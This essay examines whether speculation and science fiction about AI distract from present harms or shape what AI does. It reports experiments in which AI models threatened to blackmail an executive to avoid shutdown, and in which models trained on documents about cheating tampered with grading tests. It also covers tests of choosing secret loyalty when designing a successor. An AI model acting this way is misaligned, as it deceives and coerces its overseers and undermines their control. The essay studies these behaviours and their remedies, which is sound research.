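1. Someone describes a technology that might exist one day.
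2. They point out a serious problem it would cause.
3. They begin to treat the problem as if it were on its way, and ask what we should do about it now.
4. Ethical attention is scarce, so the time they spend on this problem is lost to technologies that are already changing people's lives.
5. Those technologies therefore get less scrutiny than they need.

Nordmann calls the third step "foreshortening the conditional". For example, one can reasonably say that if doctors could make people immortal, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Without the "if", anyone who doubts that the research will work becomes an accomplice to murder.

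A problem that only one technology could cause can't be more likely than the technology itself. People can easily forget this after a long debate about who should be allowed to live forever, much as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters seem to have forgotten how unlikely an invasion of Poland was.

Extrapolating a trend can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. A straight line through the two figures gives only 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about 22 letters. If the speed instead grew twentyfold every four years, it would pass a million bits a minute by then. As with the *AI 2027* team's model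 of automated coding, the forecast depended on the choice of curve.

A hypothetical can also come to be treated as a real prospect when the burden of proof shifts to those who doubt it. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI involved "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating our inability to rule something out as a sufficient reason to take it seriously. He preferred the way people had dealt with global warming. They first convinced themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, without calling for an ethics of life underwater.

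Nordmann's main example of a neglected technology is deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression as soon as they are switched on. It was already influencing patients' movements and moods while ethicists were discussing machines that might read thoughts. Nordmann does not object to using immortality as a thought experiment about what people value, provided nobody mistakes it for a forecast.

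### Roache's reply and the later exchange

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the issue of speculation was a red herring. She argued that if ethicists could discuss only what exists or is likely to exist, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their research should go, and ethicists would have to avoid some of their most important projects. She thought people should work on whatever protects or creates the most value, which may mean preparing for an unlikely event if it would be bad enough.

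This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning:

value of the work = chance the problem arises × harm if it does × share of the harm the work prevents

Suppose a future problem has a 1% chance of arising and would do 1,000 units of harm, while a present problem is certain to do 5 units. The expected harms are 10 and 5, so the future problem looks more important. But if early work would prevent only a tenth of the future harm, and the same effort would prevent half of the present harm, the work would prevent 1 expected unit of future harm or 2.5 units of present harm. Roache's principle therefore doesn't automatically favour future problems. Nordmann could also object that it depends on someone's estimate of the probability. A person who is free to invent enormous harms can justify almost any project by giving those harms even a tiny probability.

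By the time Nordmann and Rip (2009) returned to the subject in *Mind the gap revisited*, the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They accepted that ethicists have to speculate to some extent, but thought there was now too much speculation. Some ethicists had argued that raising an irrelevant concern is less harmful than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the other questions the same people could have studied. They gave the example of remote patient monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals but had received little attention from these ethicists. They also wanted more people to check whether promises about nanotechnology were credible.

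Armin Grunwald accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about technology if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would class it as exploratory philosophy instead of applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* is more favorable to speculation, arguing that it lets people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

Nordmann's argument depends mostly on its fourth step. The third describes a real mistake, but a careful writer can avoid it by stating the probability and keeping it in view. The objection would still apply to that writer, because a careful speculation takes as long to read as a careless one. But the fourth step requires attention to be scarce and speculation to take it from the neglected present problem. An ethicist who stops writing about immortality might turn to a present problem such as deep-brain stimulation,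 or might write about Kant instead. Neither side measured which of these happens.

Nordmann's own example also shows a risk of following his advice. Thirty of Bostrom's fifty years remain, and AI agents already write software and prove theorems. Anyone who had waited until 2026 to think about machines with goals their makers didn't intend would be starting late. One case doesn't vindicate speculation in general, since doctors still can't make anyone immortal, but it does show that an idea can seem "incredible" and still deserve attention.

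### The objection applied to AI

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The reply *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called warnings about existential risk a diversion by the same people who invested in AI companies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has said that such warnings distract from things that matter now.

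Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned these complaints into an explicit argument. Its first premise is that talk of human extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame public discussion around future risks.
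- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have influenced policy in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

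These are good reasons to doubt the first premise, but they don't rule out distraction. Swoboda and colleagues also point to steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. But suppose funding for work on present harms rises from $10 million to $12 million, and would have risen to $15 million without the extinction debate. The debate would have cost that work $3 million even though its funding grew. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may reduce discrimination without making extinction any less likely.

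In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues that the AI industry draws on science fiction to promise more than it can deliver, and that institutes with ties to companies help it by spreading speculation about AI's dangers. He complains that Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* warns about people recklessly handing control to future machines, but doesn't acknowledge that organisations already rely on flawed AI systems in a similar way. If he is right about the book, the complaint is fair, because the present cases would be useful evidence for Russell's warning.

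Grba's criticism of Bostrom is less convincing. He reads Bostrom as assuming that intelligent machines will want to dominate because humans and other animals evolved to, but Bostrom's paperclip maximiser takes control without any such desire. Grba also suggests that computer scientists often lack psychological maturity, but that has no bearing on whether their machines are dangerous.

It is reasonable to suspect companies of using warnings about AI as marketing, because a company may benefit if customers believe its product is immensely powerful. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies also talk about existential risk to look responsible and avoid pressure over the harm they cause now. Such motives are reasons to be wary of what companies say about the dangers of AI, but the dangers could still be real. Many academics and others with nothing to sell have signed the same warnings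 as the executives.

Some people reply that the two concerns support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor (2022)* argues that the harm AI already does to society and politics can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated misinformation made governments less able to cooperate during a pandemic, reducing that misinformation would help with both present and future problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the more general claim in its title. That seems right, but a regulator with enough staff for only one investigation still has to choose between present and future problems.

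### Testing the objection with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people less worried about present harm. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

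The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risks differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

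Only the fall of 0.42 supports the objection. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if none of the effects were real. After they corrected for the number of tests, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

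This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people care less about another. But participants could give every risk the highest rating, so they never had to take attention from one problem to give it to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. These are scarce, and critics of the extinction debate care about them most.

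Researchers could partly answer this question by having officials read different headlines and then divide 100 points among several AI problems. If those who read about extinction gave it 15 more points than the others did, the researchers could see whether the points came from work on bias and privacy or from something less urgent, such as promoting AI to businesses. They could also check whether organisations that start funding research on future risks cut their grants for present ones.

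Another experiment found that speculation can direct people towards ordinary harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI (2025)*, some participants read speculative stories about medical AI, some read and discussed them, and a control group did neither. The researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types and measured how widely the answers were spread, using Shannon entropy:

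*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each type. The result was 2.329 for the control group, 2.927 for those who only read the stories and 3.701 for those who also discussed them. This is as much variety as if each group had spread its answers evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. In the control group, 79% of the answers were about health, loss of services or privacy. Political harms and violence that makes use of technology came up only in the group that discussed the stories.

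The result counts against a general claim that speculation makes people overlook everyday problems. However, people who name more kinds of harm haven't necessarily identified the most serious ones, and discussion seems to have helped more than reading alone. The effect of speculation probably depends on what the stories are about.

### What films and novels leave out

In 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence brought together more than 150 experts for four workshops on how people in the English-speaking West portray AI. The Royal Society's resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), concludes that the best-known stories give AI a human body and are extremely hopeful or fearful. It warns that an emphasis on humanoid robots could draw attention away from unreliable digital infrastructure, biased decisions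 and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story.

The report summarises a study by the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who grouped the recurring hopes about intelligent machines with their opposite fears:

| Hope | Opposite fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | People lose their humanity |
| Freedom from work | People become obsolete |
| Entertainment and companionship on demand | People become alienated from each other |
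| Powerful means of defence | Machines enslave or destroy people |

The categories in the table include many of people's worries about real AI, such as loneliness and unemployment, but they leave out who benefits and who is harmed. A machine that frees its owner from work may deprive someone else of wages, and a story about what AI does to "people" in general can easily leave this out.

For *Untold AI* (2018), the designer Christopher Noessel surveyed films and television shows about AI and noted what an audience might reasonably conclude from each about the real technology. He then listed the recommendations made in a handful of manifestos and books on the future of AI, and compared the two lists. He found screen stories that reflected 22 of the recommendations but none for the other 27, or 55% of the total.

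Noessel found 12 messages in films and shows that had no connection to the experts' concerns, and he suggested that people stop telling such stories or at least label them as fantasy. The first two messages were about whether AI systems are legally persons, a question he set aside because general AI was "still a long way off". That was a common opinion in 2018, but it is a much weaker reason to set the question aside in 2026.

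Noessel later gave mock awards to films and shows that stick to the science. A work earned one point for each message that matched an expert recommendation and lost five for each distracting myth, so a film with four useful messages and one myth would score −1. He chose the penalty himself, and a smaller one could produce different winners. His list of gaps also depends on the manifestos he read. If those left out a problem, such as low pay for workers who label training data, his method would not show that it was missing from films.

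### Robots, inventors and rebellions

Robots, lone inventors and revolts suit a plot, but each of them takes the place of something that matters for real AI.

Films about killer robots show harm that is easy to see, but AI can also cause harm that is hard to notice. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to assess 100,000 claims, and it wrongly rejects 5% of them where human staff would have wrongly rejected 3%. The program denies 2,000 more people money they were entitled to, but nobody can tell from a single rejection letter that anything is wrong. The problem appears only in the statistics, and solving it may require an auditor or an appeals process, neither of which has much place in such films.

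Stories about lone inventors replace questions about institutions with questions about one person's character. In *Ex Machina*, the head of a technology company builds a humanlike robot in his isolated house and invites a young programmer to judge whether she has a mind. The audience can blame the inventor's arrogance. Real systems involve many people, who collect data, train models, buy products and write regulations, and a system can do harm even if each of them behaves decently.

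In a story about a machine uprising, the danger begins at a definite moment and all humans are on the same side. Jo Lindsay Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, argues that such plots make it hard to show how unevenly AI's harms fall on different groups. If a company uses AI to hire slightly fewer junior staff each year, for example, its shareholders may gain while school leavers lose. This happens without any machine disobeying, and the change doesn't look like a catastrophe in any single year. Walton finds that recent short fiction mostly ignores how machine learning works. Even Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), about robots that build an elevator into space, is mainly a story of oppressed workers and revolt.

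Many people who warn about future AI are also tired of these images. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, told Scientific American in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". A reader who expects a malevolent robot may miss both a biased benefits program and a serious argument about extinction, since neither depends on the machine being malicious.

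Extreme fears can have a good effect, however. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that frightening images of nuclear power had helped make safety part of the culture among its developers. By contrast, genetically modified crops became a symbol of corporate power and globalisation in the debate over their use, which can draw attention away from their actual risks and benefits.

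Some writers avoid the usual humanlike robots and revolts. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people depend on a vast system that provides for them, and they come to worship it. The system has no humanlike body and never rebels, and disaster comes when it breaks down. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AI systems govern a whole society, which lets the books explore political questions that a robot revolt would interrupt. The digital companions in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* look like animals, and their problems are mostly commercial.

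Experts who want more realistic stories can also have too narrow an idea of what is realistic. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 about the stories they thought were missing. One pointed out that much of AI's use is in factories, farms and postal sorting, which stories rarely cover. That is a good suggestion for a novelist. But almost all of the interviewees thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said that even human-level AI was "more of a question for science fiction" than a realistic prospect. A writer who followed their advice would not have written about machines that do mathematical research.

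## Can stories about AI change the future they describe?

People who complain that films show too many killer robots usually assume that stories influence what companies build and what governments regulate. If they are right, we can't judge a speculation only by whether it came true. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a warning about AI may lead people to prevent the disaster it describes, which would make the warning look false.

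### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. His example was a healthy bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money. A self-defeating prophecy leads people to act in ways that prevent what it predicts.

Suppose a serious AI accident has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast prompt enough precautions to lower the chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 60% lowers the real chance to 30%, so the forecast is wrong as soon as people read it. A forecast *p* that is still right after publication has to satisfy

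*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

which gives 40%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a number generally exists, provided that small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in how people react.

In this example, publishing the accurate forecast of 40% leaves a 40% chance of an accident, while publishing 60% leaves only a 30% chance. Someone who cares more about preventing accidents than about being right therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and readers who suspect this will take fewer precautions next time.

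A successful warning and a false alarm also look alike afterwards, because in both cases the predicted disaster doesn't happen. One can sometimes tell them apart by checking what happened to people who ignored the warning. Before 2000, some countries spent far less than others on fixing computers that might misread the new date, and they also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. This comparison isn't possible for a disaster that would affect the whole world, because those who ignored the warning and those who acted on it would share the same outcome.

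Speculation about AI can also be self-fulfilling. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* mentions *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that countries will refrain from racing for dominance in AI because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. This deterrence works only if governments expect sabotage, and a widely read paper could help create that expectation.

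### *WarGames* and computer security

The best-documented case of a film affecting policy on computers is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager connects to a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it in June 1983. A few days later, according to MEL Magazine, he described the plot in a meeting with defence experts and asked General John Vessey, the top officer in the US armed forces, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

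Officials then spent more than a year on studies and meetings, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of government computers. The journalist Fred Kaplan traced the directive to the film in a talk that the Modern War Institute at West Point has summarised.

This is fairly good evidence of influence, because we know who saw the film, what he asked and what his officials did next. It doesn't show that the directive would not have existed without the film. Vessey could answer within a week because the weakness was real and some experts already knew about it. One of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had described it in a 1967 paper. The film's writers had consulted him, and the president first heard the warning through their film.

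Reagan also used the film sensibly, treating its plot as a hypothesis and asking someone who could check it. But the film had little influence on the policy's content. NSDD-145 gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian computers, and a 1987 law took much of that role away.

The film's effect on criminal law is easier to overrate. In 1984 Congress made it a felony to obtain classified information by breaking into a computer, but by then it had been examining computer crime for about a decade. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a September 1982 hearing on an earlier bill, held more than eight months before the film came out.

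In September 1983 a House subcommittee opened its hearings on computer security with a clip from the film, and the following April it completed a report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). But members would have had a reason to act even without the film. One of the witnesses was a teenager from Milwaukee whose group had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

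*WarGames*, in which a boy almost destroys the world by breaking into a computer, may also have drawn attention to the wrong culprits. At the time, dishonest employees with authorized access were a much greater threat to computer systems than outsiders were, but a clerk who alters records makes a less exciting villain.

### President Biden, Vice President Vance and two stories about AI

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to share safety test results for the most powerful AI models with the government. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

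Reed's "already" matters because the White House was working on AI before the film came out in July 2023. It had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard AI clone a voice. The film may have made Biden more worried, but no one has identified a part of the order that he would have left out without it.

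In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Two months later the administration published an AI plan whose title began "Winning the Race".

*AI 2027* had shown a race with China ending in human extinction, so this was not the reaction Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted. But the administration had favoured fast development before Vance read the scenario, and nothing he said shows that the scenario changed a decision. A reader worried about China can finish it convinced that the race is dangerous or that America needs to win it, so an author who wants to change policy can't assume that readers will draw the intended lesson.

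### What technology leaders say they took from fiction

Company founders often credit science fiction as an influence. Elon Musk wrote in 2018 that Asimov's *Foundation* novels were fundamental to the creation of SpaceX, his rocket company. Jeff Bezos has said that the talking computer in *Star Trek* inspired Amazon's Alexa. The word "metaverse", which Mark Zuckerberg adopted for his virtual world, comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

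Such statements are weak evidence about causes. Musk was describing a company he had founded 16 years earlier, and a founder may prefer to credit an inspiring novel than to give a duller explanation. The evidence is better when it dates from the time of the decision. Sam Altman of OpenAI praised the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice assistant, for its idea of how people would use AI. OpenAI asked Scarlett Johansson, who played the assistant, to voice ChatGPT, and she refused. When the company demonstrated a talking version in May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her". The film evidently influenced how OpenAI presented the product, but the company would surely have built a voice assistant without it.

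In a popular joke, a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The novelist Charles Stross makes the same point in earnest, arguing that billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map.

The economics writer Noah Smith replies in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that Stross's examples don't fit, because novelists often present the things Stross lists (Mars colonies, orbital habitats, life extension, AI and the metaverse) as good. Fiction has friendly AI as well as hostile AI, and the people building AI say they want the friendly kind. Smith accepts that readers sometimes miss a warning. After Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of bond trading, fans asked him how to become bond traders.

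Smith finds a second complaint in Stross's article, that early magazine editors such as Hugo Gernsback filled science fiction with bad politics, which the billionaires absorbed. This would mean that the billionaires understood the stories correctly. Smith doubts that the stories gave them their views, because the genre is so varied that anyone can find a novel to agree with. A billionaire who learns from science fiction that billionaires are admirable probably believed it already. Smith admits that this is only his impression and would be very hard to test.

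The historian Jill Lepore makes a different case in her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She told Kane in *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong* that an "Artificial State" is a society in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent. She doesn't mind governments using machines to count a census or pay benefits, but she objects when the machines' owners begin to replace elected governments, which she thinks is happening now. Science fiction has imagined such a society since the 1860s, almost always as a nightmare, but she thinks technology leaders who love the genre are building it.

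When asked what these leaders get wrong, Lepore said the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had the right answer. In a 2017 article for BuzzFeed News, Chiang discussed Musk's example of an AI that covers the world in strawberry fields because its only goal is to pick strawberries. Chiang thought the machine behaved like a technology company, which pursues growth no matter how much it harms other people, and that executives feared such a machine because they couldn't imagine any other way to behave.

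Smith was answering Stross and the scholar Tyler Austin Harper at least two years before Lepore's book. He shows that the inventions on Stross's list often appear in hopeful stories, which is his best point but doesn't answer Lepore's question about who controls the inventions. Iain M. Banks's novels are hopeful about AI, but no company owns the AI systems in them, so an executive could copy the machines and leave out what makes the society in the novels attractive. However, Lepore still needs evidence that misreading science fiction caused companies to seek the power they did, since they might have sought it even if their founders had never read any.

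### Science fiction in computing research

Research papers provide evidence that doesn't depend on founders' memories. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched for "science fiction" and similar terms in 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

| Papers | Number | Share of all papers |
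|---|---|---|
| Mention science fiction at all | 83 | 1.4% |
| Mention it in a way that bears on the research | 52 | 0.9% |
| Also name a particular work or author | 21 | 0.4% |

Most of the 83 papers used the term only once. Some of the irrelevant papers quoted adults who mentioned science fiction books when describing how they search the internet, and others tested a video game set in a science fiction world. The relevant papers included work on robots, new ways of controlling computers, and design methods that involve writing stories. More than a third of the 83 appeared in the last three years of the search, 2015 to 2017, although the conference dates back to 1982.

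These figures probably understate the influence. The search would miss a paper that mentioned *Star Trek* without calling it science fiction, and a researcher inspired by a childhood novel has little reason to cite it. But the figures don't support the idea that computing researchers routinely base their work on novels.

Even a clear match between a film and an invention can mislead people about which inspired the other. In 2010, John Underkoffler demonstrated a system that people controlled by moving their hands in the air, like the one in the film *Minority Report* (2002). He had been the film's science adviser and had based its system on his own earlier research. Someone who knew only the two dates would conclude that the film had inspired the technology.

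### How a language model could learn from stories about AI

Officials and engineers can decide what to make of a story, but a language model learns from text more directly. In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including novels about murderous computers, reviews of those novels and research on how AI might go wrong. In the second stage, called post-training, its developers train it to behave as a helpful assistant.

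The worry is that a model put in the role of a powerful AI will continue the text the way stories about powerful AI usually go. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes this as role-play. The model could deceive people without wanting to, because deception would fit the pattern of those stories. Researchers call the result "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means pursuing goals or behaving in ways the makers did not intend.

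Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped draw attention to the idea, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical". He has noticed that the bad behaviour researchers find in AI systems closely matches what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been good, researchers may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions. The match alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to change what a model is trained on and see whether its behaviour changes.

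### Documents about cheating

Anthropic ran an early test of this kind. Hu, Wright and colleagues reported it as preliminary work in January 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the task's purpose, for example by tampering with the test that grades the work. The researchers generated two large sets of invented documents. One said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often cheated, and the other said it never did. Neither set contained examples of cheating that a model could copy.

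They trained several models on one set or the other. The largest model's rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after training on the other set. One of the other models showed no increase, and the researchers didn't know why.

Realistic post-training then removed most of the worst effects. For example, tampering with the marking program fell to about zero. Small increases in milder forms of cheating remained, though some may have been due to chance. The experiment shows that describing a behaviour can make it more common. But the documents discussed one named model at great length, so a novel about an imaginary robot would probably have much less effect.

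### Pretraining with good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, varying the discussion of AI in the training text. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, making up about 1% of the training text, about AI systems in risky situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

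They then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on a passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI designs its successor, the model had to choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Some questions came from articles and had matching documents in the added text, while others came from textbooks and had none. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

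| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column is for models that the researchers had also told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions and survived post-training. The evidence on bad examples is mixed. They raised the rate by six points on questions that resembled them but did not raise it on the others. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it.

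When the researchers added the bad documents only in the last 1% or so of training, the rate rose to 74%, and it was still 43% after post-training. A company could therefore do harm by adding such text late, but the novels on the internet are spread throughout pretraining.

The result for removing discussion of AI comes closest to testing the worry about existing text, and it supports that worry. But the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing fiction. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% may partly reflect a weak model that often guessed. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than working for hours as an agent.

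Tice and colleagues also tested fiction by itself, using thousands of out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kind AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast AI companion. The stories worked far less well than documents that directly described AI in risky situations. The researchers note that most of a story's words describe plot and scenery, and that reading about a kind AI companion may not teach a small model what to do when someone is about to shut it down.

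### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models by giving them control of a fictional company's email. A model would learn that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair, and models from other companies did similar things.

A year later Anthropic said publicly that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). The research behind this statement is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which did not prepare Claude to act as an agent. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI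 in the scenario had a different name, which fits the idea that it was playing a character.

The researchers then tried to change those expectations. They trained models on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories described a character's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions, and many were only about difficult conversations. With these stories added, the rates of blackmail and other bad behaviour were between about one-third and three-quarters of the rates with the other documents alone.

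Stories seem to have helped here, whereas they did little for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are much more capable, and its stories explained why the AI behaved well. Either difference could explain the results, and Kutasov and colleagues say they aren't sure which features of the stories matter.

At least one other remedy tested worked better than fiction. Examples in which Claude advised a user on an ethical problem brought misbehaviour close to zero with a tenth as much text as the 12,000 stories. Examples of Claude refusing to do wrong in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but when the responses also gave ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%.

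None of this proves that science fiction caused the blackmail, because stories about good AI could reduce it even if the model had learned blackmail from crime novels. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article preferred the explanation that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. This idea is familiar from Skynet, but novelists and machines could arrive at it independently. One model in Anthropic's tests reasoned that being shut down would end its ability to serve its assigned goal.

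To settle the question, researchers could pretrain one model on data with stories about hostile AI removed, and another on data with the same amount of unrelated fiction removed instead. They would then give both models the same post-training and run the blackmail test. If the first model blackmailed Kyle 20% of the time and the second 60%, the stories would be a major cause. If both did so 60% of the time, Anthropic's explanation would be wrong.

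### Using science fiction to test robots

Science fiction can also supply test questions. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani of Google DeepMind and Princeton University had a language model recall moments from 824 novels, films, television shows and science books in which a machine made an important decision. The model then wrote a question and several possible actions for each moment. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for instance, the computer HAL has to decide whether to let an astronaut back into the ship.

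Three people judged which actions were acceptable for 51 of the questions, and the main results use the 189 actions on which they all agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched these judgements 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when it had a revised version of Asimov's Three Laws to apply.

Good-story bias would predict the low score for fictional machines, since plots often depend on a machine behaving badly, as when HAL refuses to open the door. Gemini's high scores are less reassuring than they look, because it only judged written actions and no robot carried them out. The tests also left out cases on which people disagreed, which made the task easier. The comparison between 79.4% and 95.8% isn't quite fair either, because with rules the model had to judge whether an action broke them, which is a clearer question than whether the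 action was desirable.

Sermanet and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the paperclip maximiser is unlikely because Gemini understands that people wouldn't want it. Bostrom's machine could understand what people want and still make paperclips. In Anthropic's tests, one model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead with it. A model's opinion of HAL is therefore poor evidence about what it would do in HAL's position.

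The researchers also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in about 13,000 fictional moments. The most common reason was misunderstood instructions, at 14.8%, while self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. The labels may be unreliable, because the model worked from memory of the plots and got Skynet's reason for attacking humanity in *The Terminator* wrong. But if the labels are roughly right, fiction has many more examples of machines misunderstanding instructions than of machines fighting to survive. Anyone who blames fiction for AI systems that resist shutdown would then need to explain why those systems didn't pick up the more common fault of misunderstanding instructions.

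### What writers should conclude

Some people have concluded that writers should not publish descriptions of how AI might cause harm. After Anthropic's experiment on cheating, *Consider keeping your threat models private* warned that publishing such a description could make the harm more likely.

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project rejects this advice in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. They argue that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that post-training will matter even more as companies spend more on it. They also call anything they write "a drop in the ocean", and say AI companies can leave such text out of their training data if it does prove harmful.

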